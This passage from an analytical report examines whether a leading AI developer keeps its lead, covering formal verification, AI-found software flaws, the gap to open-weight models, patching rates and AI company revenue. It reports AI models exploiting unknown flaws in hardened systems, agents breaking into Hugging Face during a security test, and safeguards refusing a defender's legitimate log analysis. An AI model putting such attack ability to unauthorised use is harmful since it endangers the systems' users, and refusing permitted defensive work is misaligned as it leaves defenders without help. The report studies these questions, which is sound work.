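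Software also keeps changing, and a proof covers only the version it was written for. Klein and colleagues found that reverifying seL4 after adding one feature, which changed less than 5% of its code, took about a person-year. Proofs about machine code are especially fragile, since a new compiler can produce different instructions from the same source code. These problems matter less if agents can repair proofs cheaply, but the repairs give whoever runs those agents a continuing source of income. Signal, for example, would need someone to update DeepMind's proof whenever the verified code changed.

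Repeated verification also takes compute. Sun and colleagues spent $467 to verify a small component, which almost anyone could afford. DeepMind didn't disclose what it spent, but the amount was presumably much larger. A leader with far more chips than its followers could keep many more programs verified at once, even after the followers' models had caught up.

### What a proof leaves unprotected

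A verified program can still fail if its specification leaves out something important. In 2005, researchers proved the security of the handshake that protects Wi-Fi connections. Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke it by tricking devices into reinstalling a key they had already used. The proof was valid, but it did not cover when a device should install a key. The mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code was a similar problem.

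The software around a verified component can fail too. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems. The bugs came from specifications, verification tools and wrong assumptions about unverified software, not from the verified protocols. Tom's Hardware points out that an attacker could add code to the Signal app that copies messages, and the proof of the encryption library probably wouldn't catch it.

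A verification company's products may also include code without proofs. Symbolic Software (2026) says it found six vulnerabilities in libraries from one such company, CE Labs. The two most serious were in a library that one of Signal's own components relies on. The companies are in a bitter dispute about the findings, and this is Symbolic Software's account.

Hardware brings further risks. DeepMind's proof assumes that a processor follows the published rules for its instructions, but a faulty chip may not. A chip can also leak secrets while following the rules. If a program takes slightly longer when a digit of a secret key is 1, an attacker who times the program may be able to work out the key. De Moura says that proofs can rule out such leaks if the mathematical model includes timing. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes AI agents writing security software, used separate timing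 tests because its proof tool had no built-in way to check for timing leaks. Apple likewise recommends combining proofs with conventional methods, according to Greg Otto of the news site CyberScoop.

### Could verification give a country a strategic advantage?

The strategic argument is that a leading country could verify the software in its power stations, banks and weapons while its rivals' systems remained full of flaws. It could then attack those systems with less fear of retaliation in kind. De Moura's claim that verification "will be a decisive advantage" is about software teams with better tools, and his proposal to give everyone verified software would work against a national monopoly.

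The evidence for this argument is strongest for small, security-critical components. The seL4 and CompCert results show that verification can make such components much harder to break, and the Signal project shows that AI can verify complicated existing code in weeks. Nobody has shown the same for a country's infrastructure, or even for a complete phone. Chaudhuri told Wired that there was "a long distance to go" before DeepMind could scale its method to all software. According to a June presentation by Lean (2026), a standard way of turning code into statements to prove has not scaled well in proof assistants so far.

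The time available looks short for such a large task. If Chinese developers are seven months behind, they could do work like DeepMind's by about the middle of 2027. A team that took four weeks per program could verify about seven more by then. More teams could work in parallel, but each would need people who can write specifications. The country would also have to install the verified software, and many power stations and weapons go years between major updates.

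The leader's systems are no less secure when a follower catches up and verifies its own. A bank whose payment software resists attack benefits whether or not foreign banks have the same protection. The leader loses only the benefit of being better protected than its rivals, and with it some of its freedom to attack them.

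## Finding and fixing software flaws before rivals can

Almost no software in everyday use has been proven correct, and most of it contains flaws that an attacker could exploit. Some of these flaws are publicly known, and others have not yet been discovered. The first sufficiently capable AI system can search for both kinds before rival systems can. Companies and governments have paid people to look for such flaws for decades, so this is an obvious application.

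### Why one search serves both defence and attack

Suppose a model reads the code of a program that hospitals use to share X-rays and finds a flaw that would let an outsider in. The program's developer could use this discovery to write a patch that removes the flaw, but a criminal could use it to break into hospitals' computer systems. A lead in finding flaws therefore helps with both defence and attack.

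After the search for flaws, the attacker has an easier job than the defender. The attacker may need only one usable flaw and can exploit it the same day, while the defender has to write a patch and then wait for every hospital to install it.

However, a patch keeps working, while a secret flaw becomes worthless once someone else finds and fixes it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The security firm Calif found it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, found it independently. A government saving that flaw for an attack would have lost it.

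A leading country also can't use the same flaw for both attack and defense. Its rivals run much of the same software, so a public patch protects them too, while keeping the flaw secret leaves the leading country's own hospitals exposed.

Attackers can keep exploiting a known flaw until people install the patch. Publishing a patch can show attackers where the flaw was, and exploiting a known flaw is usually easier than finding a new one. A follower's model may therefore be able to attack unpatched systems before it is good enough to find new flaws.

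### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview

When Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic chose not to sell the model to the public. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix important software first. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

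Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. By the end of July, the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

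That total is probably too low, because only 33 organisations supplied figures, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. It also reports just over 9,300 patches. If each patch fixed one flaw, the patches would cover about 7% of the flaws the partners and Anthropic had found, though one patch can fix several.

Anthropic also searched open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the early counts of reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) published the later ones:

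| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |

Most of the possible flaws never reached a maintainer because people had to check them first. Outside security firms working for Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 by November and judged 94% real. Maintainers then had to write the patches, and Anthropic says some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

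*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is more critical. It compares the 217 flaws listed as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger with all 37,966 possible flaws. That comparison is unfair to the maintainers, who had received reports of only 5,087. But even Anthropic's figure of 629 patches is only 12% of the flaws it had reported.

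VulnCheck also questions the 94%. Anthropic has started offering a service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of its 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. One project is a small sample, but it suggests that skipping the outside review moves the work to the maintainers.

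According to VulnCheck, attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that it could credit Anthropic with finding. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers found them.

### OpenAI's limits on Astra

OpenAI restricted particular uses of GPT-6 Astra instead of the whole model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a single high-level goal. In tests by experts, Astra used previously unknown flaws to successfully attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

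OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It trained the public version to refuse harmful requests and initially gave only a small group of testers access to the advanced security functions. It planned to extend that access to more defenders through its Daybreak programme.

Daybreak has a Blue tier for general defence and a Red tier for authorised security research. In August, before Astra's release, the two tiers' models differed widely in how often they responded to requests for advanced security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in tests, the Red tier's specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, responded to 95% of such requests, while the version for Blue members responded to 2% and the public model to 1.5%.

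OpenAI's published results come mostly from models other than Astra. Its Patch the Planet project pays security experts to check the models' findings and help maintainers fix them. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that by 25 October the project had 1,995 findings in 68 pieces of software and had written 679 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 466. The accepted patches equal 23% of the findings, nearly twice Anthropic's 12%, though a finding here isn't necessarily a confirmed flaw.

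Patches can also introduce new faults. Exame reports that Trail of Bits, the security firm running the project with OpenAI, found 21 in more than 130 accepted changes. None weakened a security protection, but someone still had to find and repair them.

Searching for flaws, by contrast, has become cheap. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Cyber found 948 potential issues in the kernel of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* puts the cost of the search at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per issue.

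Independent evidence that AI models can find real software flaws is encouraging but limited. European Union security agencies used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, to review 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 of the potential issues and confirmed 95% of them, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

### How far behind the followers are

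Defenders' time to fix flaws runs out when attackers get a model comparable to the leader's, without safeguards that let its developer monitor and block users. That will most likely be an open-weight model, and not necessarily the nearest follower's. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which also made a large jump in hacking ability, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but OpenAI could monitor its users and block them.

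UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were four to seven months behind the frontier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

UK AISI tested the models on 70 single-skill tasks and on attacking simulated networks from start to finish. On the single-skill tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the 32-step network attack that Kimi K3 later attempted, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had similar hacking ability.

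The range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was five months behind on the separate tasks, but in the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. But UK AISI estimated that a full attempt with DeepSeek's model cost $1.19, compared with about $85 for either Opus model, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus.

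These lags may not apply to Mythos Preview. UK AISI compared the Chinese models with American models from before the April jump, and warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match that jump. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, or eight to 14 months after the April announcement. The forecast mentioned earlier, that Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, falls within that range.

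### How much defenders can patch in time

Suppose the window is six months and searching the software takes one month, leaving five months for patching. If half the remaining unpatched systems install the patches every two months, 82% of all systems will be patched when the follower catches up. If half do so every six months, only 44% will be.

More generally, let *W* be the window, *s* the time spent searching and *h* the time in which half the remaining systems get patched, all in months. The share of systems that are safe in time is

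1 − 2^(−(*W* − *s*)/*h*)

The rates here are assumptions, but they show how much depends on patching. With one month for the search, the formula gives:

| Window | Safe if half are patched every 2 months | Safe if half are patched every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 65% | 29% |
| 6 months | 82% | 44% |
| 7 months | 88% | 50% |
| 11 months | 97% | 69% |

In the six-month case, searching instantly would raise the slower group's share only from 44% to 50%, while patching three times as fast would raise it to 82%. A leader that wants to protect people may therefore do more good by helping them patch than by building a better search tool.

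Even an 82% chance that each system is safe may not be enough, because an attacker may need only one unpatched system. If a company has ten systems and each independently has an 82% chance of being safe, the chance that all ten are safe is only 14%. The real chance should be higher, because one department would probably patch many of them together.

Anthropic's open-source figures give some idea of real patching rates. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them by 2 November, more than five months later. The slower of the two assumed rates would have given 46%. Users would also still have to install the patches.

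The true patch rate may be somewhat higher, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without announcement. Maintainers may also fix the most dangerous flaws first. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported. The average presumably excluded flaws that were still unpatched.

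Companies can patch flaws faster when they own the code. In the first three weeks of a service called Claude Security, its users patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7. They made more progress than others had with Mythos Preview, a stronger model, because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

Anthropic plans to put more pressure on slow maintainers by publishing flaws sooner. It has usually given them 90 days before publishing a flaw. For flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with extensions in some cases. Faster publication helps defenders protect themselves, but if maintainers can't keep up, attackers will also learn about flaws that have no patch.

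### Searching the same software again

The arithmetic assumes that the leader's model finds every flaw the follower's model will later find. If it finds only 80% of them, the share of systems that are safe in time, averaged across flaws, falls from 82% to about 66%, because nobody will have written patches for the other 20% of flaws.

Firefox gives some reason for concern. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in the spring, but GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more in the autumn. Some may have been in code that Mozilla had added since, but others had probably been there all along. Google had been a Glasswing partner since April, yet Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* reports 62 published flaws in Chrome, all serious, that were found with a newer, unreleased Anthropic model.

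A leader can't search important software once and consider it safe, because each better model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, and new code introduces new ones. But a follower that searches the same software later may need a better model than the leader did to find anything useful, because the leader has already fixed the flaws that were easiest to find.

### The case against restriction

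Restrictions can also stop defenders from doing their work. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. OpenAI later established that it had been running the agents in a security test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. The company first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services, but safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that these models were American.

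Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. It also kept the attackers' data and the stolen passwords in-house. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". He has a commercial interest in open models, but his company's experience supports his claim.

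The incident is weaker evidence against restricting a model like Mythos Preview. A model about four months behind the frontier was good enough for Hugging Face, whose problem was that the better models it could already use refused to help. Hugging Face said the experience was "not an argument against safety measures" and advised defenders to have a suitable model ready before an attack.

Developers can reduce the problem by approving defenders in advance. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access, the lowest of which covers investigating break-ins. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic aims to answer applications for that level within a few days. That wait is fine for a company preparing for an attack, but much too long for one already dealing with an intruder.

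Approval also leaves many people out. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, while OpenAI told Fernholz that Daybreak had "thousands" of participants. The checks aren't always strict. Max Justicz, a hobbyist who looks for flaws, told Fernholz he joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. It then took him two hours with GPT-5.6 Sol to find a severe flaw affecting servers that run Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. He reported it and the maintainers fixed it, but a criminal with a convincing licence might have exploited it.

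The case for restriction is weaker the more attackers can already do with open-weight models, whose safeguards they can remove. Blocking investigators from work that GLM-5.2 can do hinders them but doesn't stop a determined attacker. Restricting the most advanced abilities still limited attackers in July, when Kimi K3 could not gain full control through any of the 41 Chrome flaws in its test.

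## Customers and revenue

The market for rented AI models gives a direct test of whether the most capable developer wins customers and keeps them.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI. By the end of 2023, OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year) was $2 billion, according to Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer. Anthropic's revenue for all of 2023 was $41 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Anthropic nonetheless reported more revenue than OpenAI less than three years later.

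### Revenue and the index

| Date | Top of the Epoch Capabilities Index | OpenAI's run rate | Anthropic's run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | $6 billion | about $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro | over $20 billion | $9 billion |
| Late May 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro | no comparable figure | $47 billion |
| End of September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | about $50 billion | about $71 billion |

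An OpenAI model was at the top on all four dates, but Anthropic's revenue grew about 70-fold while OpenAI's grew about eightfold. In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune (2026) that his company might well pass OpenAI within a year.

All the figures in the table come from the companies themselves. Friar gave OpenAI's, the last of them in a November interview cited in Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026). The most recent figure for OpenAI is less certain because it comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the run rate was the same $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's plans. Anthropic disclosed that its run rate had risen to about $81 billion by the end of October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic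 Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

The companies also count revenue differently. Suppose a bank spends $100 on Claude through Amazon's cloud service and Amazon keeps $20. Under gross accounting, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, while under net accounting it would record $80 of revenue. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) says that Anthropic's gross accounting inflates its figures compared with those of companies that report net revenue.

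Differences in how the companies count revenue could greatly affect the comparison. In late September, press reports put OpenAI's run rate at $70 billion. OpenAI later attributed the gap between that figure and $50 billion to its partners' gross revenue. If the higher figure counted sales the way Anthropic does, the two companies were almost level at the end of September, with OpenAI at $70 billion and Anthropic at $71 billion. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the two methods match.

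Quarterly revenue figures are a little more reliable, at least for Anthropic, which has to report them to the American securities regulator. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, but The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes that figure to one unnamed person. The two companies therefore grew at about the same rate that quarter, and Anthropic had pulled ahead earlier.

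### An overall lead or a lead in coding

Anthropic's fastest growth came before it had an overall lead. Its revenue run rate rose fivefold between the end of 2025 and late May 2026. During that time, none of its publicly available models led Epoch AI's index. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3 when it came out in February, against 155.9 for an OpenAI model released the same day. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 in April, 1.6 points below the best OpenAI model. These differences are well within the margin of error, so Anthropic was about level with its rivals.

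Anthropic took first place on the index in June, when Claude Fable 5 scored 161 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. ProPakistani describes this as Anthropic's first lead since 2024. Anthropic's growth slowed from more than 140% to 47% the next quarter, so an overall lead doesn't explain the earlier surge or the slowdown.

A lead in coding fits the surge better. The investment firm Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 people who build or buy AI systems for companies. Its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* estimated that Anthropic had 32% of business use of language models and OpenAI 25%, with a wider Anthropic lead in coding, 42% to 21%. The sample was small, and Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic. Still, Futurum Group also credits the growth in early 2026 mainly to business customers and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

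Coding agents also generate unusually high revenue for a company that charges by use. A chatbot can answer a request for a recipe in a few hundred words, while an agent repairing a large program may read and write millions, all of which the developer charges for. Anthropic's revenue could therefore grow much faster than its number of customers once agents became reliable enough to work for hours. On this account, Anthropic gained its advantage by having a good product ready when its models crossed the capability threshold for long programming tasks, even if rivals' models were nearly as capable.

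Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slowdown to the weaker relative quality of its models and the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra can explain only part of the slowdown, because it came out on 3 September, with less than a third of the quarter left. However, OpenAI's run rate at the end of September was 25% above what its quarterly revenue would imply, while Anthropic's was only about 5% above, so OpenAI was evidently growing faster as the quarter ended.

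That growth then stopped. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed a poor reception for GPT-6.2, the model that one test of professional work ranked first but rated bad at software engineering. This would fit the view that customers pay mainly for coding. But GPT-6.2 appeared only in November, so it can hardly explain two months without growth. Price cuts are another possible explanation. OpenAI had cut prices aggressively, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and a company that charges less has to sell more to keep its revenue steady.

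### Do customers stay?

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models through one account. The study, by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, grouped users by the month they first tried each model, then counted how many still used it in later months.

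Most groups of users who started in the same month shrank quickly, but a few did not. About 40% of those who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using that model five months later, a far higher share than among people who started later. For GPT-4o mini, only the group from its launch month had unusually high retention. Some models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, had no group with unusually high retention.

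Aubakirova and colleagues compare the fit between a model and a task to Cinderella's slipper. Software developers have tasks that no existing model can do, and they try each new release until one works. They then build their software around that model and have little reason to switch when an equally good one appears. If this is right, the first AI developer to cross a capability threshold gains customers who stay after competitors catch up.

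The data are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Aubakirova and colleagues did not observe which tasks had been impossible before, and inferred a good fit largely because users stayed. People who adopt a model in its first month may also differ from later users, for example because they are professionals with a product to run. On the other hand, the method understates how well a developer retains its customers. Someone who moved from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts as a lost user of the first model, although Anthropic kept the customer.

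Menlo's survey suggests that customers commonly upgrade to a newer model from the same supplier. Over the previous year, 66% of respondents had done so, 23% had changed nothing and only 11% had changed supplier.

Spending on OpenRouter shifted much faster in 2026. OpenAI's share of business spending there on the two companies' models was about 20% in January, nearly 60% in the weeks after GPT-6 came out and about 35% by the end of November, according to Freedom Bunker's account of a Wall Street Journal chart. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its customers are probably among the least loyal.

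In a fast-growing market, a leader can lose its position even if few of its customers leave. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier, they had earned a little under $5 billion, judging by the growth rates reported in The Straits Times and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A company that held that entire market a year earlier and kept all of that revenue, but won none of the new spending, would have seen its share fall to 18%.

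Much of the new spending comes from existing customers. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), so customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. Its total revenue had grown about 12-fold. If the two figures are comparable, those customers supplied about three quarters of the total. The period when a leader signs up customers can therefore be worth far more than the sales made during it. However, retention figures don't show how much the same customers spend with OpenAI, and many large companies use both.

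Consumers may be more loyal than businesses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, although OpenAI's models had already lost first place on the index several times. People who use a chatbot for recipes and letters have little reason to follow benchmark results. But this audience brings in less money than its size suggests. OpenAI's advertising business had recently reached $3 billion a year, or about 6% of the company's annualized revenue.

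### Why cheaper models have not won the market

Customers often choose more expensive models even when cheaper ones perform nearly as well. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) examined prices and usage on OpenRouter, together with benchmark results. Closed models cost about six times as much as open-weight models on average, and open-weight models typically reached about 90% of closed models' performance. Closed models still had 80% of the use and 96% of the revenue.

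Nagle and Yue estimate that average prices would fall by more than 70% if every customer using a closed model moved to an open-weight one that was cheaper and at least as good on the benchmarks. If the same held across the whole market, customers would have saved about $25 billion in 2025.

Possible reasons why customers don't move include the cost of switching, loyalty to familiar brands, security worries and ignorance of the alternatives. All of these would help a leader keep customers after followers catch up. *State of AI* found that price had little influence, since models that were 10% cheaper had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This finding compares different models at the same time, so it doesn't show what would happen if one developer cut its prices.

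Customers may also have good reasons to pay more. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, so one that matches a closed model on a public benchmark may fail more often on a company's own work. A model with 90% of the performance can also provide much less than 90% of the value. On a job with ten consecutive steps, an agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time finishes 90% of its jobs, while one that succeeds 90% of the time finishes only 35%. For a company that pays its programmers $100 an hour, the more reliable agent would be cheaper overall even at six times the price. Estimates of the savings from open-weight models are therefore probably too high, though nobody knows by how much.

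### GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot shows how an early position can erode even when its owner has almost every advantage. GitHub released Copilot as a preview in June 2021. It used a model from OpenAI, then the clear leader, to suggest the next lines of code as a programmer typed. Microsoft owned both GitHub, where most programmers stored their code, and VS Code, the popular editor in which they wrote it.

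By November 2024, Copilot had an annual revenue run rate of $400 million, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* (2026). Cursor, a coding tool from a start-up founded in 2022, had a run rate of $65 million. Five months later, Cursor's run rate was $200 million, and by April 2026 it was $2 billion, according to Tunguz, an investor.

Copilot kept growing too. In January 2026, Microsoft reported 4.7 million paying subscribers, 75% more than a year earlier. If they all paid the business price of $19 a month, they would bring in about $1.1 billion a year. Copilot lost its lead because most of the market's growth went to competing products.

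Followers could compete with Copilot without building models as good as OpenAI's, because OpenAI sold them the same models. Cursor's founders also copied Microsoft's open-source editor, VS Code, so programmers could switch to Cursor without moving their code or losing their familiar layout and add-ons. Many programmers already preferred Anthropic's Claude by October 2024, when GitHub added models from Anthropic and Google to Copilot, which had until then offered only OpenAI's.

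The product customers wanted had also changed. Copilot's original strength was completing a line or a function. Better models let users describe a change in words and have an agent edit many files. This was a new application with its own capability threshold, and Copilot had no head start in it. Anthropic released Claude Code to the general public in May 2025 and nine months later reported that its run-rate revenue was more than $2.5 billion. Fortune (2026) lists Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Copilot and Google's Jules as competitors in the same market.

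### When a supplier is also a rival

Cursor's success left it dependent on companies that competed for its customers. OpenAI earned money when programmers used its models in Cursor, but earned more when they used its own coding tool, Codex, instead.

Suppose a programmer pays Cursor $20 a month, of which $8 goes to OpenAI for the use of its models. If OpenAI stops supplying Cursor, it loses $8 a month for every such programmer but gains $20 for each one who moves to Codex. Ignoring other costs, OpenAI makes more money if more than 40% of them move, and less if more than 60% stay with Cursor and choose Claude from its menu. A leader can therefore profit from withholding its model only while customers have no good substitute, which for most uses means during the window.

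On 28 August 2026, OpenAI decided to cut off Cursor's access to its models. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's company xAI, had just bought Cursor for $60 billion. OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end access on 12 November and supply no future models in the meantime, including Astra. Its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership.

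OpenAI said it withdrew because it could not trust SpaceX to obey its terms. It cited a contract that Twitter broke after Musk bought the company, and Musk's admission in court about xAI. The concern is plausible, since SpaceX could have used Astra's answers for distillation too. But the withdrawal would also have helped Codex, though OpenAI did not give competition as a reason. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) said that the withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive weapon.

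OpenAI's decision to pull its models from Cursor was less of a threat than it looked. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026) quotes Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell as saying that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Programmers who still wanted OpenAI's models could install Codex inside Cursor or pay OpenAI directly, although Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) notes that paying directly would not cover automatic completion or background agents.

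OpenAI did not cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November, it extended that access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement that gave Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, access to the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models' outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

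OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. It may have been satisfied with the new protections, and it also needed the money because its revenue had stopped growing. Clubic mentions speculation that SpaceX hopes to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it already does to Anthropic for a reported $1.25 billion a month.

Anthropic had carried out a similar threat a year earlier. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. OpenAI's purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored access. In both cases the supplier was more worried about who owned its customer than about the customer's product. Cursor never lost access and Windsurf regained it within months, but a start-up that depends on one model could go bankrupt during months without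 it. This risk gives firms a reason to support several models even when one is clearly better.

### What competition authorities have found

Competition authorities have worried more about the companies that supply computing power than about the company with the best model. In an update to its review of AI foundation models, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (2024) found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It feared that such companies could restrict rivals' access to chips and data, or use their existing products to steer customers toward particular models. The authority was warning about how the market might develop and did not find that any company had broken the law.

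A 2025 US Federal Trade Commission staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, examined the contracts behind Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff concluded that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to change cloud providers and could give the investors confidential information about the developers' technology and business. The report did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

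The clearest evidence on switching comes from cloud computing. In July 2025, the British competition authority found that fewer than 1% of business customers changed cloud provider in a year. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the British market. Customers who wanted to leave had to pay to move their data and often had to rewrite software that relied on one provider's features.

Changing models is much easier. A bank that keeps its records in Amazon's cloud can replace Claude with another model that Amazon offers without moving those records. Amazon keeps the bank's business whichever developer is ahead. Changing models may become harder as agents learn a company's procedures and gain access to its email, accounts and files, because a replacement would need the same permissions and preparation. The authorities made their findings before companies used many such agents.

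### What it costs to keep the customers

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models. Its revenue grew fastest while its models were only level with the best, but the warning still makes sense because a company can lose customers by falling clearly behind, even if a small lead doesn't win many.

Avoiding that takes up most of the revenue. Anthropic swung back to a loss in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, even though its sales rose almost 50%. The company has also promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with some payments running until 2045. OpenAI's computing bill is about $750 billion through the end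 of the decade, according to Freedom Bunker.

These commitments secure chips and electricity that rivals also want, so they may outlast anything else the companies buy with their early revenue. They also make losing customers much more dangerous. Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, or 87% of its October run rate, and would still owe that money if a rival's next model took half its sales.

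## Whether a lead makes itself larger

A developer can use its best model to help build the next one. If this produces better models sooner, capturing AI research as an application could extend the developer's lead. People often call this process recursive self-improvement, though they disagree about how much of the work AI must do before the term applies.

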